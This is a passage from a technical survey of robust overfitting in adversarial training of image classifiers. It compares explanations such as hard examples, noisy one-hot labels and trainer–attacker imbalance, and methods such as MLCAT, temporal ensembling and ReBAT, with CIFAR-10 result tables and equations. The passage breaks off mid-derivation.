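The comparison is flawed, however, because VIR at least doubled the smoothing for all images. In this version β is 1.6 and the penalty has a factor of 5, so every image gets a penalty of at least 8 times the divergence, while the ordinary TRADES network used a factor of 4 on ResNet-18. Part of VIR's gain may therefore come from the stronger smoothing rather than from the unequal weights. MAIL with TRADES avoids this problem because its weights are normalised. Its advantage over TRADES was 2.5 points on ResNet-18 but only 0.5 on a Wide ResNet, about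 the size of the variation between runs.

### Which claims the results refute

Tests with AutoAttack refuted the claim that shifting cross-entropy weight from guarded to attackable images makes networks more robust. On CIFAR-10, the methods that shifted weight most directly lost robustness in all four studies, and the less harmful versions were about as robust as plain adversarial training. The results also weakened the crowding-out explanation that had motivated the weights, because networks did no better on attackable images when the guarded ones lost their influence.

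The broader idea that some training images matter more than others held up. SOVR worked best when it singled out a minority of images, and MART and EWAT showed gains on SVHN. Selective adversarial training also uses this idea, attacking only a chosen subset of the training images. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) lists the logit margin, the cross-entropy loss and the entropy of the network's output as existing criteria for choosing that subset.

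None of these experiments directly tested whether networks are short of capacity. Wang, Liu and colleagues took the higher accuracy of their Wide ResNet as confirmation of a shortage. Every method in Kanai's results also gained between 3 and 6 points from the larger network. A shortage of capacity would produce such gains, but so would anything else that makes large networks generalise better.

Kanai and colleagues described SOVR as a remedy for underfitting, since it raises robustness on the training images and relies on some of the gain carrying over to new ones. But the gap between training and test accuracy widened whenever they applied the new loss to more images or gave it a larger weight. Beyond a certain point, fitting the difficult images more closely made the network less robust on new ones.

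## The view that fitting hard examples does the harm

The widening gap in Kanai's experiments suggests giving hard examples less weight, the opposite of what GAIRAT prescribes. Hard examples are the training images whose adversarial loss is high on average over training. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for giving them less weight in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. They argue that robustness declines late in training because the network starts to fit these images.

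### Ranking images by difficulty

Liu and colleagues record the adversarial loss of each training image in every epoch and average it over the whole run. The difficulty of an image x is its rank on this average, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

$$d(x)=P\big(\bar L(x)>\bar L(\tilde x)\big)+\tfrac12\,P\big(\bar L(x)=\bar L(\tilde x)\big)$$

Here L̄ is the average loss, and x̃ is an image drawn at random from the training set. If an image has a higher average loss than 45,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, its difficulty is about 0.9. (The numbers printed above the paper's sample images use the reverse scale, with the hardest near 0.) The easiest airplane images look much alike, while the hardest are far more varied and include some that are ambiguous or wrongly labelled.

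The difficulty ranking of images hardly depends on the network. An image's difficulty changed by 0.03 on average between a ResNet-18 and a much larger Wide ResNet, while two unrelated rankings would differ by about 0.33. The ranking depends more on the attack, with an average change of 0.17 between ordinary and PGD training. A shortage of capacity is still possible, because the same images can be hardest for two networks that differ in how many of them they fit.

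### Training on only the easiest or the hardest images

The main experiment trained a ResNet-18 for 200 epochs on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 from each class, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. On 10,000 randomly chosen images, PGD training showed the usual robust overfitting. On the 10,000 easiest, robust test error did not rise. On the 10,000 hardest, the network learned almost nothing that carried over to the test set. Liu and colleagues then trained on the hardest images for up to 600 epochs, lowered the learning rate and tried the Adam optimiser instead, but test robustness stayed close to chance.

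Ordinary training on the same kind of subset gave reasonable test accuracy, so hard images are not useless in general. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured this contrast in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*. They ranked images by how often the network misclassified them during training. In Liu's tests, this gave nearly the same order as ranking by average loss, with a correlation of about 0.95. The table gives test accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

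| Training images | Ordinary training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, unaltered images | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46 | 61.63 | 39.56 |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60 | 19.92 | 8.68 |

The two subsets are about equally useful for ordinary training, but adversarial training on the hard subset produces a network with robust accuracy below the 10% expected from random guessing. Liu and colleagues also found that the damage from hard images grows with the perturbation budget.

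These experiments show that training on hard images alone produces no robustness. They are weaker evidence about normal training, in which the network learns from the easy images first and hard images make up only part of each batch.

### The late phase on the full training set

Liu and colleagues divided the full training set into ten groups by difficulty and tracked the average loss of each. Early in training, loss fell fastest in the easiest group. Later, it fell fastest in the harder groups, while robust test error rose.

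The timing fits this explanation, but it would fit others too. Late in training, the easy images have little loss left, so any further drop in training loss has to come mostly from the hard ones, whatever causes robustness on new images to decline.

In the first of two experiments, Lee and colleagues trained one network on all of CIFAR-10 and another without the 5,000 hardest images, then attacked both on those 5,000. The network trained on them reached up to 100% robust accuracy, compared with 0% for the network trained without them. When the researchers repeated this with the 5,000 easiest images, the network that had never seen them still classified many of them correctly under attack. Part of the result follows from how the images were chosen, since images that stay hard throughout training are those that the other images do little to help classify. But the experiment shows that the network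 fits the hardest images by memorising them one by one.

In the second experiment, they gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images, a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training set. Accuracy on unaltered test images fell, but robust accuracy stayed about the same as with the true labels. Randomly labeling the 5,000 easiest images instead lowered both kinds of accuracy.

### Removing hard examples

Liu and colleagues tested whether hard images should be removed from training. They trained on the 10,000 easiest images and then added the next easiest, 10,000 at a time. The added images still improved robustness with early stopping, but without it they brought back the late decline in robustness. Liu and colleagues concluded that training should use hard images, but differently from the others.

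Lee and colleagues got a more favourable result from deletion. Deleting the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 87.19% to 84.70%. Deleting the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. The gain from deleting hard images peaked at about 20% of the training set and then reversed. It also shrank at smaller perturbation budgets, and the best share to delete changed with the budget, so practitioners have no fixed threshold to reuse.

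### Why hard examples might hurt in theory

Liu and colleagues proved a version of their claim for a linear classifier. In their model, images come from K groups, and an image of class y (+1 or −1) in group k is y·r_k·η plus random noise, where η is a fixed direction of length 1. A larger r_k puts the two classes farther apart, which makes the group easier. They train the classifier on n images from a single group l and test it on all groups.

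Under an ℓ2 budget, adversarial training by gradient descent turns the weights towards the max-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the two classes. As in a support vector machine, only the images nearest the boundary determine it. The expected robust test error is then

$$R=\sum_{k}p_k\,\Phi\big(r_k\,g(r_l)-\varepsilon\big)$$

where p_k is the share of group k and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The factor g(r_l) is the cosine of the angle between the learned direction and η. It grows with r_l, because noise misleads the classifier less when the classes are far apart.

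Suppose the test images have r = 3, and g is 0.9 for a classifier trained on an easy group and 0.6 for one trained on a hard group. Without an attack, the first misclassifies 0.3% of test images and the second 3.6%. At ε = 1, the rates are 4.5% and 21.2%. The gap grows from about 3 percentage points to 17, which is consistent with the finding that hard images do more harm at larger budgets.

The result assumes far more input values than training images. One condition is that the number of input values exceeds 10·n·log n, where n is the number of training images. For 10,000 images, that is more than 920,000 values, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072. In the model, adversarial and ordinary training also converge to the same direction, so ε matters only during testing. The model therefore cannot explain why the hardest CIFAR-10 images are useful for ordinary training but useless for adversarial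 training.

For nonlinear networks, Liu and colleagues used the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the network's output can change as the input changes. A network with a small constant is hard to attack. They proved a lower bound that, for a network with very many parameters, is roughly

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\gamma}{2^{7}}\sqrt{\frac{n\,m}{b\,c\,\log(4WJ/\gamma)}},\qquad \gamma=\sigma_l^2+h^2(C,\varepsilon)-C$$

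Here n is the number of training images, m the number of input values and b the number of parameters. The constant c describes how tightly the data cluster, and W and J limit the size of the weights and their effect on the output. The bound moves with γ, which has three ingredients:

- σ_l² measures how uncertain the label is once the image is known, and stands for difficulty;
- C is the adversarial training loss, here a mean squared error;
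- h(C, ε) is the least that the output of a network with training loss C can vary within the budget, and it does not shrink as ε grows.

As the network fits its training images, C falls and the bound rises. The bound is higher for harder images and larger budgets. The theorem does not apply when γ is negative, as it typically is early in training.

The direction of these effects matches the experiments, but the bound is very weak. With 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, a network of about 11 million parameters and c = 1, it stays below 0.03 regardless of difficulty. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the true constant rises when the bound does.

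Finding the exact constant of a large network requires too much computation, so Liu and colleagues estimated upper bounds for networks trained on 10,000 images each. The table lists these bounds in units of 10,000.

| Budget (ℓ∞) | Easiest images | Random images | Hardest images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.9 | 29.0 | 72.4 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 80.0 | 117.6 |
| 8/255 | 14.5 | 93.6 | 567.2 |

At 8/255, the Lipschitz estimate for the hardest images is 39 times the one for the easiest. The estimate for a network trained on the full set started close to the one for easy images and ended close to the one for hard images. However, the estimates rose in every run, including the run on easy images, where robust test error did not rise. A growing Lipschitz estimate is therefore not enough to produce robust overfitting.

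### One-hot labels as noise

In Liu's theorem, a hard image is one whose label is in doubt, and σ_l² is that uncertainty. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) had already used this idea to explain robust overfitting in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, where they also tested whether networks can memorise random labels under attack. A one-hot label gives one class a probability of 1 and all others 0. Some images lie close to the decision boundary, and an attack moves them closer to it or across it. A sensible classifier would be unsure about such an altered image, but adversarial training pushes the network towards full confidence in the original label. On this account, the labels of some adversarial examples are effectively wrong, and robustness falls when the network starts to memorise them.

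They gave two pieces of evidence. Robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets, where the altered images stay close to the originals and their labels still fit. And when they trained two networks from different random starting weights, the ranking of the training images by adversarial loss was largely the same, with a Kendall coefficient of 0.85 (1 means identical order and 0 means no relation). Both findings are consistent with the label-noise account, but neither shows that noisy labels cause robust overfitting, and the second shows only that the same images are hard for both networks.

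Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, tried to prove that the noise exists. (This is Chengyu Dong; Yinpeng Dong led the work on memorisation.) Every image has a true distribution over labels, which one can picture as the votes of many careful annotators. An attack shifts this distribution, but training copies the old label. If an attack turns a picture that everyone would call a cat into one that only 90% would, then a label of "cat" on many such pictures is wrong for a tenth of them. Apart from a correction that vanishes as the number of images grows, their lower bound on the share of wrong labels is

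$$p_e\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\varepsilon\,(1-q)\,\sigma_m}{2L}-\frac{\varepsilon^2\,\sigma_M}{4}$$

Here q is the data quality, the average probability of the assigned label given the image. L limits the slope of the true class's probability, and σ_m and σ_M are its smallest and largest curvature near the image. For moderate ε, the guaranteed noise grows with ε and shrinks as the images become less ambiguous. If every image is unambiguous, q is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. The proof also requires σ_m to be positive, a strong condition that nobody can check for photographs.

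The experiments by Chengyu Dong and colleagues are more persuasive than the bound. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then trained a new network on the altered images in the ordinary way. The new network overfitted markedly when the attack budget was large, for example 16/255. Adding random Gaussian noise to the images instead caused no overfitting, even at 80/255. Since the altered images never changed during training, overfitting can occur without an attack that keeps adapting to the network. The small data set and the doubled budget probably exaggerate the effect compared with normal adversarial training.

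They also trained for far longer than usual, at a fixed learning rate. With a fairly large Wide ResNet, robust test error fell, rose, and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. With a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and with a small one it fell throughout. Ordinary training also shows the fall, rise and second fall, a pattern called double descent, mostly when many training labels are wrong.

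Wrong labels already in the data set do similar damage. *How benign is benign overfitting?* reports that, on a simple task built from handwritten digits, adversarial error rose sharply as the share of wrong labels grew, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly. Some of the hardest CIFAR-10 images are mislabelled, so both kinds of noise may contribute to the harm.

### Softer labels

If one-hot labels cause the harm, training should stop insisting on them. Yinpeng Dong and colleagues keep a running average pᵢ of the network's predictions for each unaltered image, and penalise predictions on the adversarial example that stray from it:

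$$p_i\leftarrow \eta\,p_i+(1-\eta)\,f(x_i),\qquad \text{loss}=L(f(x_i'),y_i)+w\,\|f(x_i')-\hat p_i\|_2^2$$

Here x′ᵢ is the adversarial example, p̂ᵢ is the average rescaled to sum to 1, η is 0.9, and w rises gradually to 30. If there are two classes and the average gives the true class a probability of 0.6, cross-entropy alone would push the network's confidence in that class on the adversarial example towards 1. With the penalty at full strength, the loss is lowest at a confidence of about 0.61. Images the network already classifies confidently have averages near 1, so the penalty hardly affects them.

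They compared this method, temporal ensembling, with several others on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack in percent.

| Method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.74 | 41.84 | 5.90 |
| Label smoothing | 49.02 | 44.39 | 4.63 |
| Co-teaching | 49.60 | 48.49 | 1.11 |
| Self-adaptive training | 50.21 | 49.73 | 0.48 |
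| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.42 | 49.83 | 0.59 |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59 | 49.62 | 0.97 |

Label smoothing gives the correct class slightly less than full probability on every image. It helped much less than the methods that adjust the label to the image. Co-teaching trains two networks, each picking out images with apparently clean labels for the other. It does worse than the three methods below it, and Yinpeng Dong's team attributed this to the loss of training data. Those three are within 0.4 points of each other, so the results support softer labels in general more than any particular method. On SVHN, temporal ensembling raised the best checkpoint from 46.61% to 51.44% and the final one from 38.24% to 50.61%. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the best checkpoint's accuracy on unaltered images by 1.4 points.

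Chengyu Dong and colleagues trained a network adversarially, then used its predictions to make labels for a second training run. They adjusted the confidence of the predictions and mixed them with the one-hot labels, choosing the confidence adjustment and the mixing proportion by testing on held-out adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the drop in AutoAttack accuracy from the best to the final checkpoint shrank from 5.93 points to 0.25, and the best checkpoint's accuracy rose from 47.35% to 49.05%.

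In 2026, Lee and colleagues applied label smoothing to one part of the training set at a time. Smoothing the labels of only the hardest images raised robust accuracy about as much as deleting those images, and it reduced accuracy on unaltered images less. Smoothing the labels of the easy images lowered robust accuracy. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing, therefore smooths each label in proportion to the image's difficulty.

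### Budgets and targets that adapt to each image

Two earlier methods had reduced robust overfitting, but there was no agreed explanation for why they worked. In *Instance adaptive adversarial training*, Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman (2019) mainly wanted to recover accuracy on unaltered images. They argued that a uniform budget makes the task impossible, because the neighbourhood of a bird photograph may contain images that look like deer. The distances that Yang's team measured on the CIFAR-10 training set rule out such overlaps at 8/255, so the argument must depend on images outside that set.

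Their method gives each image its own budget εᵢ and updates it whenever the image comes up:

1. It attacks the image with a budget slightly larger than εᵢ. If the network still classifies the image correctly, the larger budget becomes the target.
2. Otherwise it tries εᵢ itself, and keeps it if the network resists.
3. If the network fails there too, the target is slightly smaller than εᵢ.
4. The new εᵢ is a weighted average of the old value and the target.

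The method trains on clean versions of images that the network already misclassifies. For about the first ten epochs, it uses the same perturbation budget for every image, because the budgets would otherwise collapse while the network's accuracy is still near chance.

With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, accuracy on unaltered images rose from 86.85% to 91.34%, and accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack rose from 44.84% to 46.54%. On CIFAR-100, unaltered accuracy rose by 9.2 points and robust accuracy fell by 1.1. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 gained 11.7 points on unaltered images but lost 13.1 under attack at the full budget of 16/255. These tests used PGD and attacks transferred from other networks. MMA, which also gives each image its own budget and leaves misclassified images unattacked, did badly under AutoAttack, so the gain in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 needs to be checked with AutoAttack too.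 *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (2024) presents a later variant that sets the budget from a measure of how vulnerable the unaltered image is.

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, change the labels during training instead. Each image's target starts as its one-hot label. After an initial period, every epoch replaces the target with 0.9 times itself plus 0.1 times the network's current prediction. An image's weight in the loss is the largest probability in its target. If the network keeps giving a mislabelled image probability 0.1 for the assigned class and 0.9 for another, the other class overtakes it in the target in the eighth epoch of these updates. The weight is then about one half, and it rises again as the target moves further towards the new class. Combined with TRADES on CIFAR-10, this improved accuracy under twenty-step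 PGD by 1 to 3 points and greatly reduced the late decline.

Liu and colleagues reran both methods and showed that neither requires the network to fit hard images with both full perturbations and their original labels. Balaji's method gave hard images smaller perturbation budgets, with a correlation of 0.88 between difficulty rank and budget size. Self-adaptive training gave the hardest images much smaller weights, and the network matched their adapted targets far more often than their original labels.

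They then applied the principle to a fast version of adversarial training that takes one PGD step per update and saves each image's perturbation as the starting point for the next epoch. On CIFAR-10 with a Wide ResNet, this method scored 44.48% under AutoAttack. Weighting each image by the network's probability for its true class under attack raised the score to 46.15%. Adaptive targets, made of nine parts running average and one part one-hot label, raised it to 51.17%. The strongest other fast method in their comparison reached 51.12% but needed more than four times the computation.

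The gains were smaller when they fine-tuned an already robust network on 500,000 extra images. After five epochs, accuracy under AutoAttack was 55.49% with plain adversarial training, 56.41% with the same weighting, and 56.99% with the weighting plus a TRADES-style penalty.

### Upweighting and downweighting compared

Hard and attackable images largely overlap, because an image that PGD breaks in a few steps throughout training also has a high average loss. The two prescriptions therefore conflict. In the earlier batch of three adversarial examples, to which the network gives true-class probabilities of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95, Liu's weighting assigns 3%, 33% and 63% of the weight, while MAIL with plain adversarial training assigns 99% to the first example.

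Liu and colleagues cite GAIRAT's failure under stronger attacks as support for their view, but this support is weaker than it seems, because Kanai's margins suggest that GAIRAT failed largely because the guarded images lost their protection. SOVR is a better test, because it trains harder on the images with the smallest margins without neglecting the rest. It gained 1.4 points under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. Softer labels gained 2.5 to 2.9 points at the best checkpoint in Yinpeng Dong's comparison, with the same type of network and the same budget. Training harder on images near the boundary can therefore help, even if softening the labels seems to help more. The two findings are compatible if the images near the boundary are still learnable and the harm comes from the most extreme ones, as Lee's turning point at 20% suggests.

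Ge, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Example Exploitation Can Alleviate Critical Challenges in Adversarial Training*, argued that hard and easy images serve different purposes. They scored each image by a running average of the probability the network assigns to its true class under attack. They called the lowest-scoring 30% accuracy-crucial (roughly, the hard images) and the highest-scoring 30% robustness-crucial (roughly, the easy ones). Then they trained with TRADES and, after the first cut in the learning rate, changed the weight of one part of the loss for one group at a time.

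Raising the weight of the ordinary classification loss on hard images from 1 to 1.5 improved test accuracy but made robust overfitting severe. Lowering it to 0.5 relieved the overfitting but greatly reduced accuracy. The same changes on easy images had little effect. For the smoothing penalty, the best trade-off came from weakening it on hard images and strengthening it on easy ones.

This explains why deleting hard images raises robust accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy, because memorising them helps the network recognise unusual unaltered images. Ge and colleagues concluded that the network should still learn to classify hard images, but should be trained less strongly for robustness on them. They gave each image its own smoothing factor, which increases with the image's score. This improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under twenty-step PGD for both TRADES and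 temporal ensembling.

Ge and colleagues' advice contradicts the results for VIR and MAIL, which smoothed vulnerable images more than others and beat ordinary TRADES under AutoAttack. Their comparison also has the same flaw as VIR's. Robust overfitting eased as they raised the largest factor from 10 to 20 while keeping the smallest at 1, but this also raised the average factor from 5.5 to 10.5, compared with 6 in ordinary TRADES. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from more smoothing overall.

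## The view that the course of training is to blame

Hard images and doubtful labels are in the training set from the first epoch, but robustness on new images declines only late in training, usually after the learning rate has fallen. Several groups have therefore looked for the cause in what changes during training, such as the loss on individual images, the balance between the network and the attack, and the features the network relies on.

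### Images whose loss becomes small

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, argued that robust overfitting comes from images the network already fits well. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at seven perturbation budgets from 0 to 10/255 and recorded the adversarial loss of each training image. At small budgets, where robustness did not decline late in training, most images had a small loss. At larger budgets, some images had small losses and others had large ones.

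Either the large-loss or the small-loss images could be responsible, so they removed each group in turn at a budget of 8/255. Removing the large-loss images from about epoch 100, when the learning rate first fell, did not prevent robust overfitting, but removing the small-loss images from the start of training eliminated it. They found that images whose loss became small after epoch 100 caused most of the decline, rather than those whose loss was already small. Their explanation is that once the network easily resists the altered version of an image, further training on that image adds no robustness and eventually does harm.

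The ablation would probably reduce overfitting even if small-loss images had no special property. Dropping every image whose loss falls below a threshold keeps the network from fitting any image beyond that threshold, which amounts to early stopping for each image separately.

The remedy, minimum loss constrained adversarial training (MLCAT), keeps all the images but raises any loss below the threshold, which is 1.5 on CIFAR-10. A loss of 1.5 means the network gives the true class a probability of about 22% under attack, while random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of 2.3. Images with a "small" loss therefore include some that the network barely classifies correctly and some that it gets wrong.

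One version of MLCAT multiplies each small loss by the factor that raises it to 1.5, so a loss of 0.1 is multiplied by 15. The other shifts the network's weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss on the small-loss images, computes the training gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent.

| Training method | PGD-20, best | PGD-20, final | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
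|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 52.29 | 44.43 | 47.99 | 42.08 |
| MLCAT, loss scaling | 56.90 | 56.87 | 28.12 | 26.93 |
| MLCAT, weight perturbation | 58.48 | 57.65 | 50.70 | 50.32 |

Loss scaling fails under AutoAttack in the same way as GAIRAT, although the two methods shift weight towards opposite images. Yu, Han and colleagues replied that they designed loss scaling only to verify the cause of overfitting. But a network with 28% robust accuracy has little robustness to lose, so its flat curve is poor evidence for that cause.

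MLCAT's weight perturbation works, and it also raised accuracy under AutoAttack on SVHN and CIFAR-100. However, its focus on small-loss images may not matter much. An older method, adversarial weight perturbation, shifts the weights to raise the loss on the whole batch. Yu, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared the two on the same network in *On the Onset of Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*. Accuracy fell from 50.12% at the best checkpoint to 49.85% at the end with the older method, and from 50.54% to 50.46% with MLCAT.

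### Small-loss images and hard images

Liu and Yu classified images differently, which may explain why the small-loss account seems to contradict Liu's claim that hard images do the harm. Liu averaged each image's loss over the whole run, while Yu looked at the loss at one moment. An image with a loss of 2.5 for the first hundred epochs and 0.5 for the next hundred averages 1.5, which may make it hard by Liu's ranking, but it is a small-loss image throughout the second half.

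The training curves of Lee and colleagues suggest that such images are common. After the learning rate fell at epoch 100, robust accuracy did not change on the 10,000 easiest training images but began to rise on the 10,000 hardest. Robustness on the test set began to fall at the same time. The images whose loss became small at that point were therefore probably among the harder ones.

Removing large-loss images may have failed to stop the overfitting because it left in the moderately hard images, which the network could still fit. Liu's experiments support this, since adding the next-easiest images to the 10,000 easiest was enough to bring back the decline.

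*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* counts the images involved. Lee and Chung trained 60 networks for each of several architectures, using six training methods and ten random seeds, and tested each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 ResNet-18 networks failed on the same 5,217 images. In their mathematical model, a network cannot represent the feature that would make these images robustly recognisable. The remaining loss pushes it to memorise noise in them instead, and this noise eventually overpowers the robust feature it learned from the other images.

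The number of such images falls to 1,559 for the large WRN-34-10, but in Yu, Han and colleagues' experiments it overfit about as much as the 18-layer network. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 6.04 points for WRN-34-10 and 5.91 for the 18-layer network, which suggests that the number of such images does not determine the damage. A larger network may be able to memorise its fewer remaining images more completely.

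### Varying the images and the perturbations separately

Chaojian Yu led both the MLCAT study and the onset study, which tested whether the images themselves or the perturbations cause the harm. Yu, Shi and colleagues trained three identical networks up to epoch 100, then treated images with a loss below 1.5 differently in each. The first network continued as before, the second stopped training on those images, and the third trained on them without any attack.

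Only the second network largely escaped robust overfitting. It differed from the third only in lacking the unaltered images, so Yu, Shi and colleagues concluded that these images cause the overfitting and the perturbations do not.

That conclusion goes too far, because training on unattacked images can reduce robustness for a separate reason. It lets the network use any helpful feature, including ones an attacker can easily change. Their next experiment shows that the perturbations matter a good deal. They varied the budget for small-loss images only and tested every network at 8/255. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent.

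| Budget for small-loss images | Unaltered images, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.57 | 45.17 | 36.61 | 8.56 |
| 8/255 | 81.92 | 47.74 | 41.42 | 6.32 |
| 12/255 | 80.49 | 48.59 | 45.36 | 3.23 |
| 16/255 | 77.48 | 49.11 | 46.24 | 2.87 |
| 24/255 | 74.24 | 46.86 | 44.63 | 2.23 |

Attacking the well-fitted images harder roughly halved the decline in robust accuracy and raised its peak by 1.4 points, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 4.4 points. Yu, Shi and colleagues wrote that at 16/255 the network "exhibits almost no robust overfitting", but its robust accuracy still dropped by almost three points.

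Data augmentation also helped. Randomly altering small-loss images until they made up no more than 60% of each batch raised the final accuracy under AutoAttack from 41.61% to 44.44%. A limit of 20% reduced the drop from peak to final accuracy to 1.9 points, but also lowered the peak from 47.77% to 45.18%.

Yu, Shi and colleagues attribute the decline to "non-effective features", which are robust on the training images but not on new ones. This nearly restates the definition of robust overfitting. Their more informative claim is that these features multiply as the gap grows between the network's fit to the training images and its fit to new ones.

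They also used it to explain why GAIRAT and MLCAT both reduce overfitting, although GAIRAT plays down small-loss images and MLCAT emphasises them. But GAIRAT and the loss-scaling version of MLCAT are both far less robust than plain adversarial training when tested with AutoAttack, which removes much of the puzzle.

### A game between trainer and attacker

The min-max objective can be read as a game between a trainer, who adjusts the weights, and an attacker, who alters the images. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, argued that robust overfitting begins when one player becomes stronger and the other does not. A lower learning rate strengthens the trainer by letting it fit finer detail, while the attacker keeps the same ten steps and budget of 8/255. In their experiments, test robustness stayed level if the learning rate never fell, and began to decline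 whenever they cut it.

The proposed mechanism relies on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the label but that an attacker can reverse within the perturbation budget. Suppose the attack adds faint cat-like patterns to a training image of a dog, and the network calls it a cat. Before the learning rate is cut, the network cannot correct the mistake. After the cut, it memorises the right answer and so learns to associate those cat-like patterns with dogs. A new photograph of a cat already contains such patterns, so the attacker can strengthen them to make the network answer "dog".

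Several experiments support this story:

- Wang, Li and colleagues collected altered training images that the network misclassified at epoch 60. Without a cut in the learning rate, the network later classified fewer than 25% of them correctly. With a cut, it got most of them right.
- They added non-robust features to the training images before adversarial training. Stronger features reduced test robustness more, and the damage was much smaller without a cut.
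- If the network had often mistaken dogs for cats in training before the cut, it tended to mistake more cats for dogs in testing afterwards. Without a cut, there was almost no such correlation.

Larger cuts also caused more overfitting. Overfitting grew with the attack budget up to about 10/255 and then shrank. Wang, Li and colleagues explain this by saying that a weak attacker creates few non-robust features, and a very strong one creates features that are too hard to memorise.

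Lee and colleagues proved a similar result for hard images with a simplified model. In this model, hard images have a "memorisation feature" that withstands attack on the training images but not on new ones. If a tenth of the training images are hard, a tenth of the classifier's weight (before rescaling) goes to this feature. Robust accuracy on new images falls as the share of hard images grows. The proof rests mainly on the assumption that such a feature exists.

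### Rebalancing by restraining the trainer

If the trainer has become too strong, one can weaken it or strengthen the attacker. Wang, Li and colleagues' method, ReBAT, weakens the trainer in two ways. It cuts the learning rate by a smaller factor than the usual ten, and it adds a term to the loss:

$$L_{\mathrm{CE}}(f_\theta(x),y)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f_\theta(x)\,\|\,f_\varphi(x)\big)$$

Here x is an adversarial example, θ the current weights and φ a running average of past weights. The second term discourages the network's predictions from moving quickly away from those of its averaged version. A variant called ReBAT++ also raises the attack budget after the cut. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

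| Training method | ResNet-18, best | ResNet-18, final | WRN-34-10, best | WRN-34-10, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 47.51 | 42.31 | 51.94 | 45.87 |
| Weight averaging alone | 49.89 | 43.83 | 52.65 | 46.34 |
| ReBAT | 51.13 | 51.22 | 54.78 | 54.80 |
| ReBAT++ | 51.49 | 51.39 | 54.80 | 54.91 |

With ReBAT, the decline disappeared and the peak rose by about three points on both networks. On unaltered images, the final ResNet-18 scored 81.91% with ReBAT, compared with 84.67% for plain adversarial training. When Wang, Li and colleagues combined ReBAT with CutMix, which pastes patches of one image into another, training for 500 epochs instead of 200 raised final accuracy from 50.22% to 51.32%. Weight averaging with CutMix gained only 0.11 points from the longer training.

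A shortage of capacity would call for the opposite of restraining the trainer. The two views are easier to reconcile in terms of effective capacity, because the learning rate changes what a network can fit without changing its size. Before the learning rate is cut, the network fails on most of the altered images that it once misclassified, which looks like a shortage of capacity. After the cut, it fits those images in a way that does not carry over to new ones. The larger network remains 3.6 points ahead under ReBAT, so size still helps when the trainer is restrained.

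The game explains the decline better than it explains the jump in robustness just after the cut.

### Features that several classes share

Wei and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the network first learns and then discards features that belong to more than one class, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks. A shared feature helps tell an automobile from a frog, but it also raises the score for "truck", which increases the loss when labels are one-hot. Once the loss is low, the network can reduce it further by relying on features that only one class has.

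To measure this, they used the last layer of the network, where each class score is a sum of feature values multiplied by weights. For each class, they averaged each of these products over attacked test images. They then computed the cosine similarity between the resulting lists for every pair of classes and added up the positive values. This sum, the class attribution similarity (CAS), can be at most 90 because ten classes give 90 ordered pairs. The table shows CAS and robust accuracy (RA, in percent) for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10.

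| Training budget | CAS, epoch 10 | CAS, best | CAS, final | RA, epoch 10 | RA, best | RA, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

At 8/255, the average similarity between two classes falls from 0.28 at the best checkpoint to 0.10 at the end. At larger budgets, the network learns fewer shared features, so it has fewer to lose, which fits its smaller decline. Wei and colleagues found the same fall on CIFAR-100, on Tiny ImageNet and in a vision transformer, a different type of network. With distillation, where a teacher network supplies soft labels, CAS hardly changed between the best and final checkpoints.

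But CAS does not determine robustness. At 8/255, the network at epoch 10 has a much higher CAS than the final one, yet is 5.6 points less robust. The fall in CAS could also be a side effect, because a network that grows more confident on its training images tends to separate its classes anyway.

Their theoretical model has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two, and all features have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The classifier puts weight w₁ on a class's own feature and w₂ on the shared ones. Working through their robust loss, with a penalty of strength λ on the size of the weights, gives

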